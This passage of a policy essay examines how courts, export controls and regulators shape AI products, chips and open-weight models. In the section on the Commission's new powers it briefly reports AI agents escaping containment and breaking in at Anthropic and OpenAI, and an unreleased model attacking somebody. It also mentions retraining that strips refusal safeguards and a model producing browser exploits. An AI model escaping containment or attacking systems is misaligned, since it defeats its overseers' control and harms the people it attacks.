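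The two sides are partly talking about different laws. The executive order's disclaimer of licensing covers only its own section, whereas the action against Anthropic rested on export law, under which Lutnick explicitly demanded a licence in his letter. A developer can therefore release a new model without asking anyone and still lose it three days later. Managers who think that likely enough will ask first because, by the break-even calculation, even a small chance of losing a leading product can outweigh a fortnight's delay.

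The best evidence of whether the framework is voluntary would be the government's response to a company that refused a request and released its model anyway. But while the rules are secret, outsiders can hardly tell whether any company has done this. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* in October that the public still didn't know which models the framework covered, and The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

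Some federal agencies have turned to older laws. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission into whether several leading AI companies have treated consumers unfairly or deceptively. The firm expects the commission to demand documents and testimony from executives.

### The Pentagon as a customer

Governments also select technologies by buying them. A large buyer's conditions can work like a regulation for every company that wants to sell to it, and no legislature has to vote on them.

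Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted new terms allowing it to use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. When the talks failed in February, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Herrera and Nolan note that no American business had received that label before. A day later, OpenAI signed an agreement to supply AI for classified systems.

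Losing the contract would have hurt Anthropic very little. Even if it had earned the full $200 million in one year, that was less than 2 per cent of the $14 billion annual rate of revenue it reported in February. The label was more damaging because it also barred the Pentagon's suppliers from using Claude in their military work, and they might find it simpler to drop Claude altogether. Anthropic estimates its losses in the billions, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, but no court has confirmed this.

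Hegseth had made the designation under two laws, and the courts have disagreed about them. In August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation under the first law. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* summarises her 59-page order. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond. She also found that the Pentagon had misunderstood how the technology worked, and that the company could easily have explained it.

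In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law. The majority accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse military tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as saying the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The ruling covers work for the Defense Department but does not bar Claude from the rest of the government.

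Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, and the government opposed this on 18 November. Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed similar rulings three times since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The restriction stands in the meantime. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that agencies could now use a law once aimed at hostile or compromised suppliers against any American company whose product restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do.

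Military purchasing therefore favoured models with fewer limits on their use, while the Commerce Department's order in June favoured models with stronger safeguards. The limits were of different kinds, but Anthropic faced both demands from the same government. It still grew, and in November it raised about $81 billion in the largest stock market flotation on record, so the exclusion removed Claude from one important set of customers without making it uncompetitive elsewhere.

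### Character.AI and Cruise

The effect of law is harder to separate from commercial weakness when a company was already losing money. Character.AI let people talk to invented characters, and many of its users were teenagers. In October 2024 a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself after months of conversations with one of its chatbots. Other families brought similar cases. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed, and that November the company stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026 it agreed to settle several of the lawsuits.

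Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In November, TechSpot reported that 42 state attorneys general were trying to stop the company from selling users' chats. In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction for a little over $32 million. Investors had once valued the company at more than $1 billion. Character.AI has said that the service will keep running and that the accounts and data of users under 18 will not pass to the buyer. A court still has to approve the sale.

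The lawsuits probably contributed to the company's collapse, because they cost money and led it to turn away some of its keenest users. But it had other problems. Its founders had returned to Google in 2024 under a deal worth a reported $2.7 billion, most users paid nothing, and larger companies also offered chatbots that could play characters. Without the company's detailed accounts, nobody can say which of these was decisive. The lawsuits' effect on the product is clearer, since the service has survived but teenagers have lost its main feature.

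Cruise, the driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, lost its permits and later its funding. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits. The department said Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its cars and had not at first shown officials the video of the dragging. Cruise then took its driverless cars off the road nationwide.

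General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. The company cited the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. These problems came partly from the loss of Cruise's permits, which had set it back more than a year in its most important market and led to the departure of much of its leadership. A more patient parent company might still have continued.

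Waymo, Cruise's main rival, operated in the same city under the same regulators. It kept its permits and expanded to other cities. Passengers in San Francisco could therefore still take a driverless taxi after the authorities removed Cruise over a serious accident and a lack of candour. The intervention had almost no effect on the technology's survival, despite its large effect on which companies competed.

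### Lawsuits over training data

A copyright lawsuit led Ross Intelligence, which was building an AI search engine for lawyers, to close before any judge had decided whether it had broken the law. In 2020 Thomson Reuters, which owns the rival service Westlaw, sued Ross for training its system on Westlaw's summaries of court decisions. Ross closed in January 2021, saying the lawsuit had left it unable to raise money. Four years later a federal judge ruled that the copying was not fair use, the exception that allows some copying without permission. Ross appealed, but winning would not bring the product back.

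Anthropic survived a much larger claim. Authors sued it in 2024 for copying their books, and in June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, but keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million such copies. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files.

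The maximum penalty for wilful infringement is $150,000 a work, so a trial could in theory have cost

500,000 × $150,000 = $75 billion,

about 41 per cent of the $183 billion at which investors valued Anthropic that September. The actual settlement came to about 0.8 per cent, far below the 8.3 per cent break-even in the earlier example, and Claude stayed on sale.

The ruling did affect how companies obtain training data. Developers now have a court decision that supports buying and scanning books, and they face a bill of thousands of dollars for each pirated copy they download. Anthropic had already begun buying and scanning printed books in 2024. This is a mild form of steering, which users of the finished model may never notice.

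Ross couldn't pay to keep defending itself, whereas Anthropic could pay $1.5 billion and continue. The difference had little to do with which company had behaved worse. When lawsuits cost roughly the same for everyone, they burden small companies most and may leave the market to companies that can afford to settle.

### Clearview's unpaid fines

Clearview AI has collected billions of photos of faces from the internet and sells a search engine that police can use to identify people. Between 2022 and 2024, the data protection authorities of Italy, Greece, France, the Netherlands and Britain fined it roughly €100 million in total. The company has no office or customers in the European Union, argues that European law doesn't apply to it, and has not paid the EU fines. The expected penalty depends on how much an authority can collect, so for Clearview it has been close to zero.

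European law had more influence over Clearview's potential customers than over the company itself. In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the country's police for using the service unlawfully, and a police force can't ignore its own country's regulator the way an American company can. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has also banned the untargeted scraping of facial images to build facial recognition databases. European police therefore can't readily search Clearview's database, although it still contains Europeans' faces.

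American law restricted Clearview directly. Illinois requires businesses to get consent before collecting someone's face print, and in 2022 Clearview settled a case there by agreeing to stop selling its database to most private companies anywhere in the United States. It kept selling to police and federal agencies, so the law turned a product that banks and shops might have used into a specialised one for American law enforcement.

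An Italian order against OpenAI in 2023 shows that whether a service survives regulation can depend on whether the company wants to stay in the market. Italy's data protection authority objected to how ChatGPT handled personal information, and OpenAI blocked Italian users on 31 March. It restored the service four weeks later with an age check, clearer privacy notices and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days of the block, then recovered as more people got around it with tools that hide a user's location.

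### The Commission's new powers

The AI Act gives the European Commission more power over companies that want European customers. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, restrict them or withdraw them from the market, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

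The fixed sum exceeds 3 per cent of turnover for any company with turnover below €500 million. For a provider with turnover of €100 million, it could amount to 15 per cent of annual turnover, more than enough to put a violator behind in the earlier example. For the largest providers, exclusion from the European market remains a greater threat than the fine.

The Commission has not yet shown how it will use these powers. On 4 December 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed break-ins by escaped AI agents, like the July incident at OpenAI. According to The Next Web, the Commission had reportedly asked them by mid-October how they test and contain their models.

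Some lawyers think the companies have a good defence, since the Act exempts research and testing done before a product goes on sale. If they are right, the Commission could withdraw a chatbot that millions of people use but could do little about an unreleased model that had attacked somebody. A company might then keep its most dangerous experiments longer in the laboratory, where European law has the least reach.

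### How often law is the reason

Famous cases can't show how often law ends an AI project. For a broader view, Chappidi and Singh's *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) reviewed about 160 academic, journalistic and industry sources and sorted the reasons for dropping AI systems into six groups. It then counted how often each group appeared in two collections of real cases.

The first collection came from a public database of AI incidents and controversies. It had 2,109 entries in October 2025, and 143 of them mentioned a response such as suspension or withdrawal. Chappidi and Singh removed 52 of these because they did not involve AI or because the system had only changed or had come back, which left 91. The second collection came from a survey of people who work on AI systems. The 28 usable replies described 12 abandoned projects and 5 that the respondents thought their organisations should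 have abandoned.

| Reason that contributed | Incident database (91 cases) | Survey (17 cases) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ethical concerns | 89% | 18% |
| Feedback or protest from people affected | 49% | 47% |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | 41% | 6% |
| Problems during development | 25% | 82% |
| Priorities within the organisation | 11% | 53% |
| Lack of money, staff or computing power | 4% | 53% |

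Legal concerns contributed to 37 (41 per cent) of the 91 public cases (the paper's text gives 38) but only one of the 17 in the survey. A case could have several causes, so the 41 per cent can include systems abandoned partly for other reasons. The public cases also come from a database set up to record controversies, and 85 per cent of the abandoned systems in it were already in use, which is when regulators, journalists and claimants are likely to notice them. The survey describes ordinary projects, most of which failed earlier because the data were poor or the model didn't work well enough.

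The survey is too small to show that law rarely matters inside companies. Only one of the 12 projects that organisations actually abandoned involved a legal concern. But even if legal concerns contributed to 30 per cent of all decisions to abandon a project, about one in twelve random samples of this size would include at most one such case. The respondents were also volunteers recruited through professional networks. Neither collection can include systems that nobody proposed because everyone knew they would be illegal.

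Legal reasons can also be reported as financial ones. A manager who drops a project because compliance would be too expensive may report a lack of money. Conversely, cost can play a part in a withdrawal that seems to be about something else. Critics of Alpaca, a language model from Stanford University, worried about misinformation, but when the university took the public version offline, its spokesperson mentioned the cost of running it.

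Many systems in the database were never fully abandoned. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, and later resumed testing in Pittsburgh. HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, removed its facial analysis but kept the rest of the product. Some survey respondents also expected their organisations to return to abandoned projects, in one case as soon as staff had more time.

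## Chips and downloadable AI models

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours because it was a hosted model. No company can withdraw an open-weight model this way, because anyone can download its trained parameters (its weights) and run it on suitable hardware. An authority that wants to limit such models has to restrict either the equipment developers need to train them or the businesses that offer or use them.

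### From chip factories to model files

The number of people an authority has to watch differs greatly from one stage of the AI supply chain to the next:

| Stage | Main actors | What outsiders can see | Whether an authority can reverse it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip-making equipment | One maker of the most advanced machines | Almost every sale | Partly, by stopping repairs and spare parts |
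| Chips | A few designers and one dominant manufacturer | The factories, but rarely a single chip | Seldom, once the chips are abroad |
| Data centres | Five companies own most of the capacity | Buildings, cooling and power supply | Yes, by closing them |
| Training | Probably a few dozen companies at large scale | Very little | Only before the run ends |
| Hosted access | A handful of leading providers and many small ones | The service itself | Yes, within hours |
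| Downloaded weights | Unknown, possibly millions of people | Almost nothing | No |

The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Each machine weighs about 180 tonnes and depends on ASML's engineers for maintenance, so it would be hard for a buyer to hide one. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to sell one to China. But in December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype, though it had not yet made usable chips. British spinning machines had reached America in a similar way, through people who had worked with them in Britain.

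Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. Governments can easily find both companies, but the chips are harder to track because a single one fits in a suitcase. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that US export rules assume someone can check who uses a chip after its sale, notice when a shipment is diverted, and stop the same customer from renting equivalent chips elsewhere. The rules provide no means of doing any of this.

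Data centres are much easier to find. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own an estimated 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of studies by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images and a model of the cooling equipment to estimate that one Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of power for its computers. But satellite images can't show what those computers are doing.

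A training run takes weeks or months and produces a file. If a model has a trillion parameters and each takes up four bits, the file size is

10¹² × 4/8 = 5 × 10¹¹ bytes,

or 500 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Before the run, an authority could have withheld thousands of chips. Afterwards it has to control a file that anyone can copy perfectly.

### US chip controls on China

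In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The rule covered chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Like the makers of file-sharing programs, Nvidia designed its products around the legal limits. Its H800 calculated as fast as its best chip, the H100, but exchanged data more slowly. A year later the US government extended the rule to cover chips like the H800, and Nvidia designed the H20, which calculated less than a sixth as fast as the H100 but had plenty of memory and ran finished models well.

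In January 2025 the Biden administration published a broader plan, the AI Diffusion Rule. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts that the rule would have capped the computing power that many countries, including some American allies, could import. The Trump administration announced in May that it would drop the rule, which never took effect.

In April 2025 the US government began requiring licences for the H20. It relented in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip. In December President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, an improved H100. The H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip, but it was still valuable. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, found that 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented AI chip clusters mainly used chips from the same generation, Hopper.

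Some officials thought that selling the H200 would slow China's efforts to make its own chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* counters that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions the Commerce Department set in January. For example, sales to China could not exceed half of Nvidia's sales to American customers, and the chips had to pass through the United States for testing and were subject to a 25 per cent tariff.

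Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending on 25 October 2026. In November it announced that it had stopped shipping them, but did not say why. About 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not yet let them in.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The researchers counted almost 300,000 H100-equivalents in indictments and news reports. Half of these came from one case, in which US prosecutors accused Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware through a front company. The researchers also estimated how many dealers sell such chips in China, where reselling them is legal, and how many each one sells.

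The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. A count of 100,000 detected chips would mean a true total of 125,000 if investigators and journalists detect 80 per cent of smuggling, but a million if they detect 10 per cent. Epoch AI considers both rates possible and takes about 25 per cent as its middle value, partly because that is a typical detection rate for tax evasion.

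The newsletter ChinaTalk had earlier estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents. This only weakly supports Epoch AI's estimate, because ChinaTalk started from an older study whose method Epoch AI also borrowed. Customs records provide more independent evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling may not explain the whole gap, because countries often differ in how they record goods that pass through a third port.

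Chinese companies had obtained roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from domestic factories. At Epoch AI's middle estimate, smuggling added more than half that number. Even so, China has received only about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022, including the chips it makes itself, against 72 per cent for the United States. Before the rules tightened in 2023, Nvidia got 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre revenue from China and the other restricted countries. Revenue and computing power are different measures, but the comparison suggests that China's share would be much larger if its companies could buy freely.

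American law is only part of the reason for the shortage. The H200 calculates about as fast as the H100, so the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong have almost as much computing power as all the chips smuggled by the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's middle estimate. The Chinese government kept them out partly to create customers for domestic chips. That policy has had some success. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports that Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips. But the average Chinese chip is much less powerful than one of Nvidia's best. Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate, mainly because it can't get enough fast memory.

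Chinese companies have also rented chips in other countries, which the export rules generally allowed. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that the Institute for Progress expected rented chips to supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to limit such rentals. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) explains that a data centre anywhere now needs a licence for its American chips if it will give Chinese companies access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences for advanced chips, because the department thinks smugglers are especially likely to use those countries.

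Martin Lau, president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China". Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, so much of the effect won't appear until 2027. The department can enforce the rule against companies outside its territory because they want to keep buying American chips, which gives it a sanction to use against them.

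### Whether scarcity made Chinese developers more efficient

Smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so for many Chinese buyers export controls work like a heavy tax. This can change which engineering work is worth doing. Suppose a developer needs 2,000 chips at $30,000 each, and its engineers could cut that number by 40 per cent with a $30 million software rewrite. At the normal price, the rewrite saves 800 × $30,000 = $24 million, which is less than it costs. At double the price, it saves $48 million, so it is worth doing.

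DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. To compensate for the slow connections between these chips, its engineers reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processor cores for moving data. Only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters are active at a time, which also saves computing power. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments and staff. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) treats such models as a response to the export controls. It also suggests that models people can run themselves became more attractive because access to American hosted models was uncertain.

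Sceptics reply that DeepSeek had good chips. The H800 did calculations as fast as the H100, and the company bought its H800s before the stricter rule of October 2023. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. American companies have also become more efficient without such a shortage. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, set a recent low in the price of reaching a fixed score on a science test.

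Newer Chinese models may not have been trained under such scarcity. Before training, a developer fills a model with random numbers, and the software divides this job among the chip's cores. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* explains that the resulting pattern depends on the number of cores, which is 132 in Nvidia's Hopper chips but 148 or 152 in its newer Blackwell chips. The research group UnemploymentLabs looked for these patterns in published weights and found signs of Blackwell chips in six models that four Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, had released since April 2026.

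The United States doesn't allow exports of Blackwell chips to China, but the companies could have rented them legally abroad. The Vanguard USA's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) reports that the researchers could not tell where the chips were, how the companies got access to them, or whether anyone had broken the law. The patterns show which chips created the models' starting values, but only suggest that the same chips did the training.

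Another possible explanation for low costs is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. This can save much of the expense of discovering how to produce those answers. Many people in the industry believe Chinese developers have relied heavily on distillation, though several of those developers deny it.

The controls probably pushed DeepSeek towards some of its methods, since its work on coping with slow connections would have been pointless with faster ones. There is much less reason to think that scarcity helped Chinese developers overall. A company that learns to do more with each chip still gains from having more chips, and Chinese companies have gone to great trouble and expense to get them.

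### How far behind the open models are

Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models, while American companies make the strongest hosted ones. Epoch AI compares the two groups on a general capability index, and its *Open-weight models* page also covers hacking skills. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* describes a test of one Chinese model by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports on a British government study. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives the most recent estimate.

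| Who made the estimate | What it covers | When | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | General capability | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | DeepSeek V4 Pro, several fields | Spring 2026 | About 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Hacking skills | August 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking skills | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
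| Tom's Hardware | General capability | November 2026 | Up to 9 months |

The estimates don't show a clear trend. The British institute thought the gap had been six to ten months in 2025 and had since narrowed, while the American centre thought it was widening. In late November 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests in a way that slightly hurt Chinese models.

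The November rule on renting chips can't explain that difference, because Kimi K3.1 Pro came out before the rule, though future models may show its effect. Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, has reportedly delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips.

### Why nobody can recall a released model

A company that releases an open-weight model can't turn off the copies. A copy runs without a password or a connection to the company, and its owner can rename it, compress it or train it further. Chip controls can't help either. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that they may slow the training of future models but can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained.

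In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of LLaMA, a language model. Within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum as a BitTorrent download. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing them. Even near-universal obedience would not have been enough. If 1,000 people have a file and each has a 99 per cent chance of deleting it when told to, the chance that every copy disappears is

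0.99^1,000 ≈ 0.00004,

or about 1 in 23,000, and a single remaining copy can replace all the others.

People who download a model can also remove its restrictions. DeepSeek's models avoid topics that the Chinese government censors. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to answer questions on those topics. Chinese law still governed DeepSeek's own service in China, but not Perplexity's version. The same kind of retraining can remove a model's refusal to help with a cyberattack.

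Law can still affect how many people use a model, because the websites that host weights have addresses, owners and payment providers. In July 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image-generating models, blocked visitors from Britain because it could not afford to comply with the country's online safety law. Determined users could find a model elsewhere, as foreigners who wanted PGP could in the 1990s, but many casual users would not bother.

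The largest open-weight models also need expensive hardware. A 500-gigabyte model won't fit in a home computer's memory, so most people who use one pay a company to run it. The smaller models that people can run themselves are much weaker. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B, for example, scores 20 on the index, compared with 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. A government could therefore keep most people from using a dangerous large model by banning cloud companies from offering it, at least until home computers improve.

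Banning a developer's own service achieves less when the model can be downloaded, because other companies can still offer it. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop handling Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. Within days of the order, Microsoft and Amazon were offering DeepSeek's R1 model from their own data centres. A law that applied to every business using the model would reach companies like these, since they have assets and licences to lose.

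A government can also regulate future releases. The EU's AI Act exempts many open-weight models from some of its paperwork, but not those powerful enough to pose what it calls systemic risk. US policymakers have discussed restricting Chinese open-weight models, and Singh reports that a leading Chinese laboratory is worried about this. Without new releases, the available open-weight models would fall further behind hosted ones, which would make them less attractive to businesses but no less capable of causing harm.

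Mozilla publishes the code of Firefox security fixes shortly before users receive the update. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu, had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. Zhipu could release a safer model, but anyone who already has GLM 5.3 would keep this ability.

### How falling costs weaken a control

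The cost of using AI at a fixed level of performance falls very quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The price fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

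If that rate continued, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost

$1,000/13² ≈ $6

in two years. Suppose the task is an attack like those on Firefox. At $1,000 each, someone with $10,000 can afford ten attempts, but at $6 the same person can afford more than 1,600. The law and the model need not have changed at all, but the authorities would have many more people to watch.

The fall may be slower in practice. Roodman and Bye found that prices drop fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, and that two years later the rate is 4.7-fold a year. At that rate the $1,000 task would still cost about $45 after two years. The rate also varies between tests: *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research that found a yearly fall of 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another. Prices can also fall because investors are covering a company's losses, in which case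 they may rise again.

These figures cover the cost of using a model. Training a new one is a separate expense, which people who download finished weights avoid. The cost of training a model to a given level is also falling, though estimates of the rate differ. A common estimate is that better methods cut the computing power needed about threefold a year, while *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* proposes a far higher figure for developers who follow others. Chips are also improving, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the gain in performance per dollar at 49 per cent a year.

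Even with the lower figure for better methods, the cost of repeating a training run falls by a factor of 3 × 1.49, or about 4.5, each year. A run that costs $100 million today would cost about $5 million in two years. Better methods also weaken any fixed limit on chips. If Chinese companies may rent 750 H100s without a licence and methods improve threefold each year, two years from now those 750 chips could do what takes 6,750 today. To keep restricting capability to the same degree, the Commerce Department would have to keep lowering its limit, which would bring more and more ordinary businesses under the rule.

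### The case for controlling the frontier

Chip controls can still matter if people care most about the strongest models, because those keep getting more expensive to build. Epoch AI finds that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and that the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold. It also reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Few organisations can spend that much, and their data centres are among the largest buildings in the industry. Authorities may therefore gain control over the strongest models even as they lose control over older capabilities.

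The size of the possible delay depends on the difference in computing power. The United States has about seven times as much as China. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, and a Chinese developer can always use a seventh as much computing power as the American leader, it reaches the leader's present scale after

log 7/log 5 ≈ 1.2 years,

or between 14 and 15 months. Most measured gaps are only four to nine months, so Chinese developers must be making up some of the difference in other ways. Rented chips and distillation could both contribute, and a country can also concentrate its chips in a few companies.

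Chips matter after training too, because each running copy of a model needs computing power. If two companies have the same weights but one has a tenth of the other's chips, that company can run only about a tenth as many agents at the same speed. Chip controls can therefore limit how widely an army or a company uses a model, even one that anyone can download.

The value of a lead depends on what people fear. In a commercial or military contest, a six-month lead can be valuable for as long as it lasts. If the danger is a fixed ability, such as writing an attack on a browser, the lead only gives defenders six months to prepare. They can use a stronger hosted model to find and fix flaws before attackers have a comparable one, but the fixes also have to reach users. The Firefox attacks worked because users hadn't yet received fixes that already existed.

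Supporters of a slowdown also want a lead so that American companies can be careful. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (December 2026), Qian agreed that a shortage of advanced chips and memory was holding China back and leaving its researchers less free to try new ideas. But when Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States had to be before it could slow down, nobody had a clear answer.
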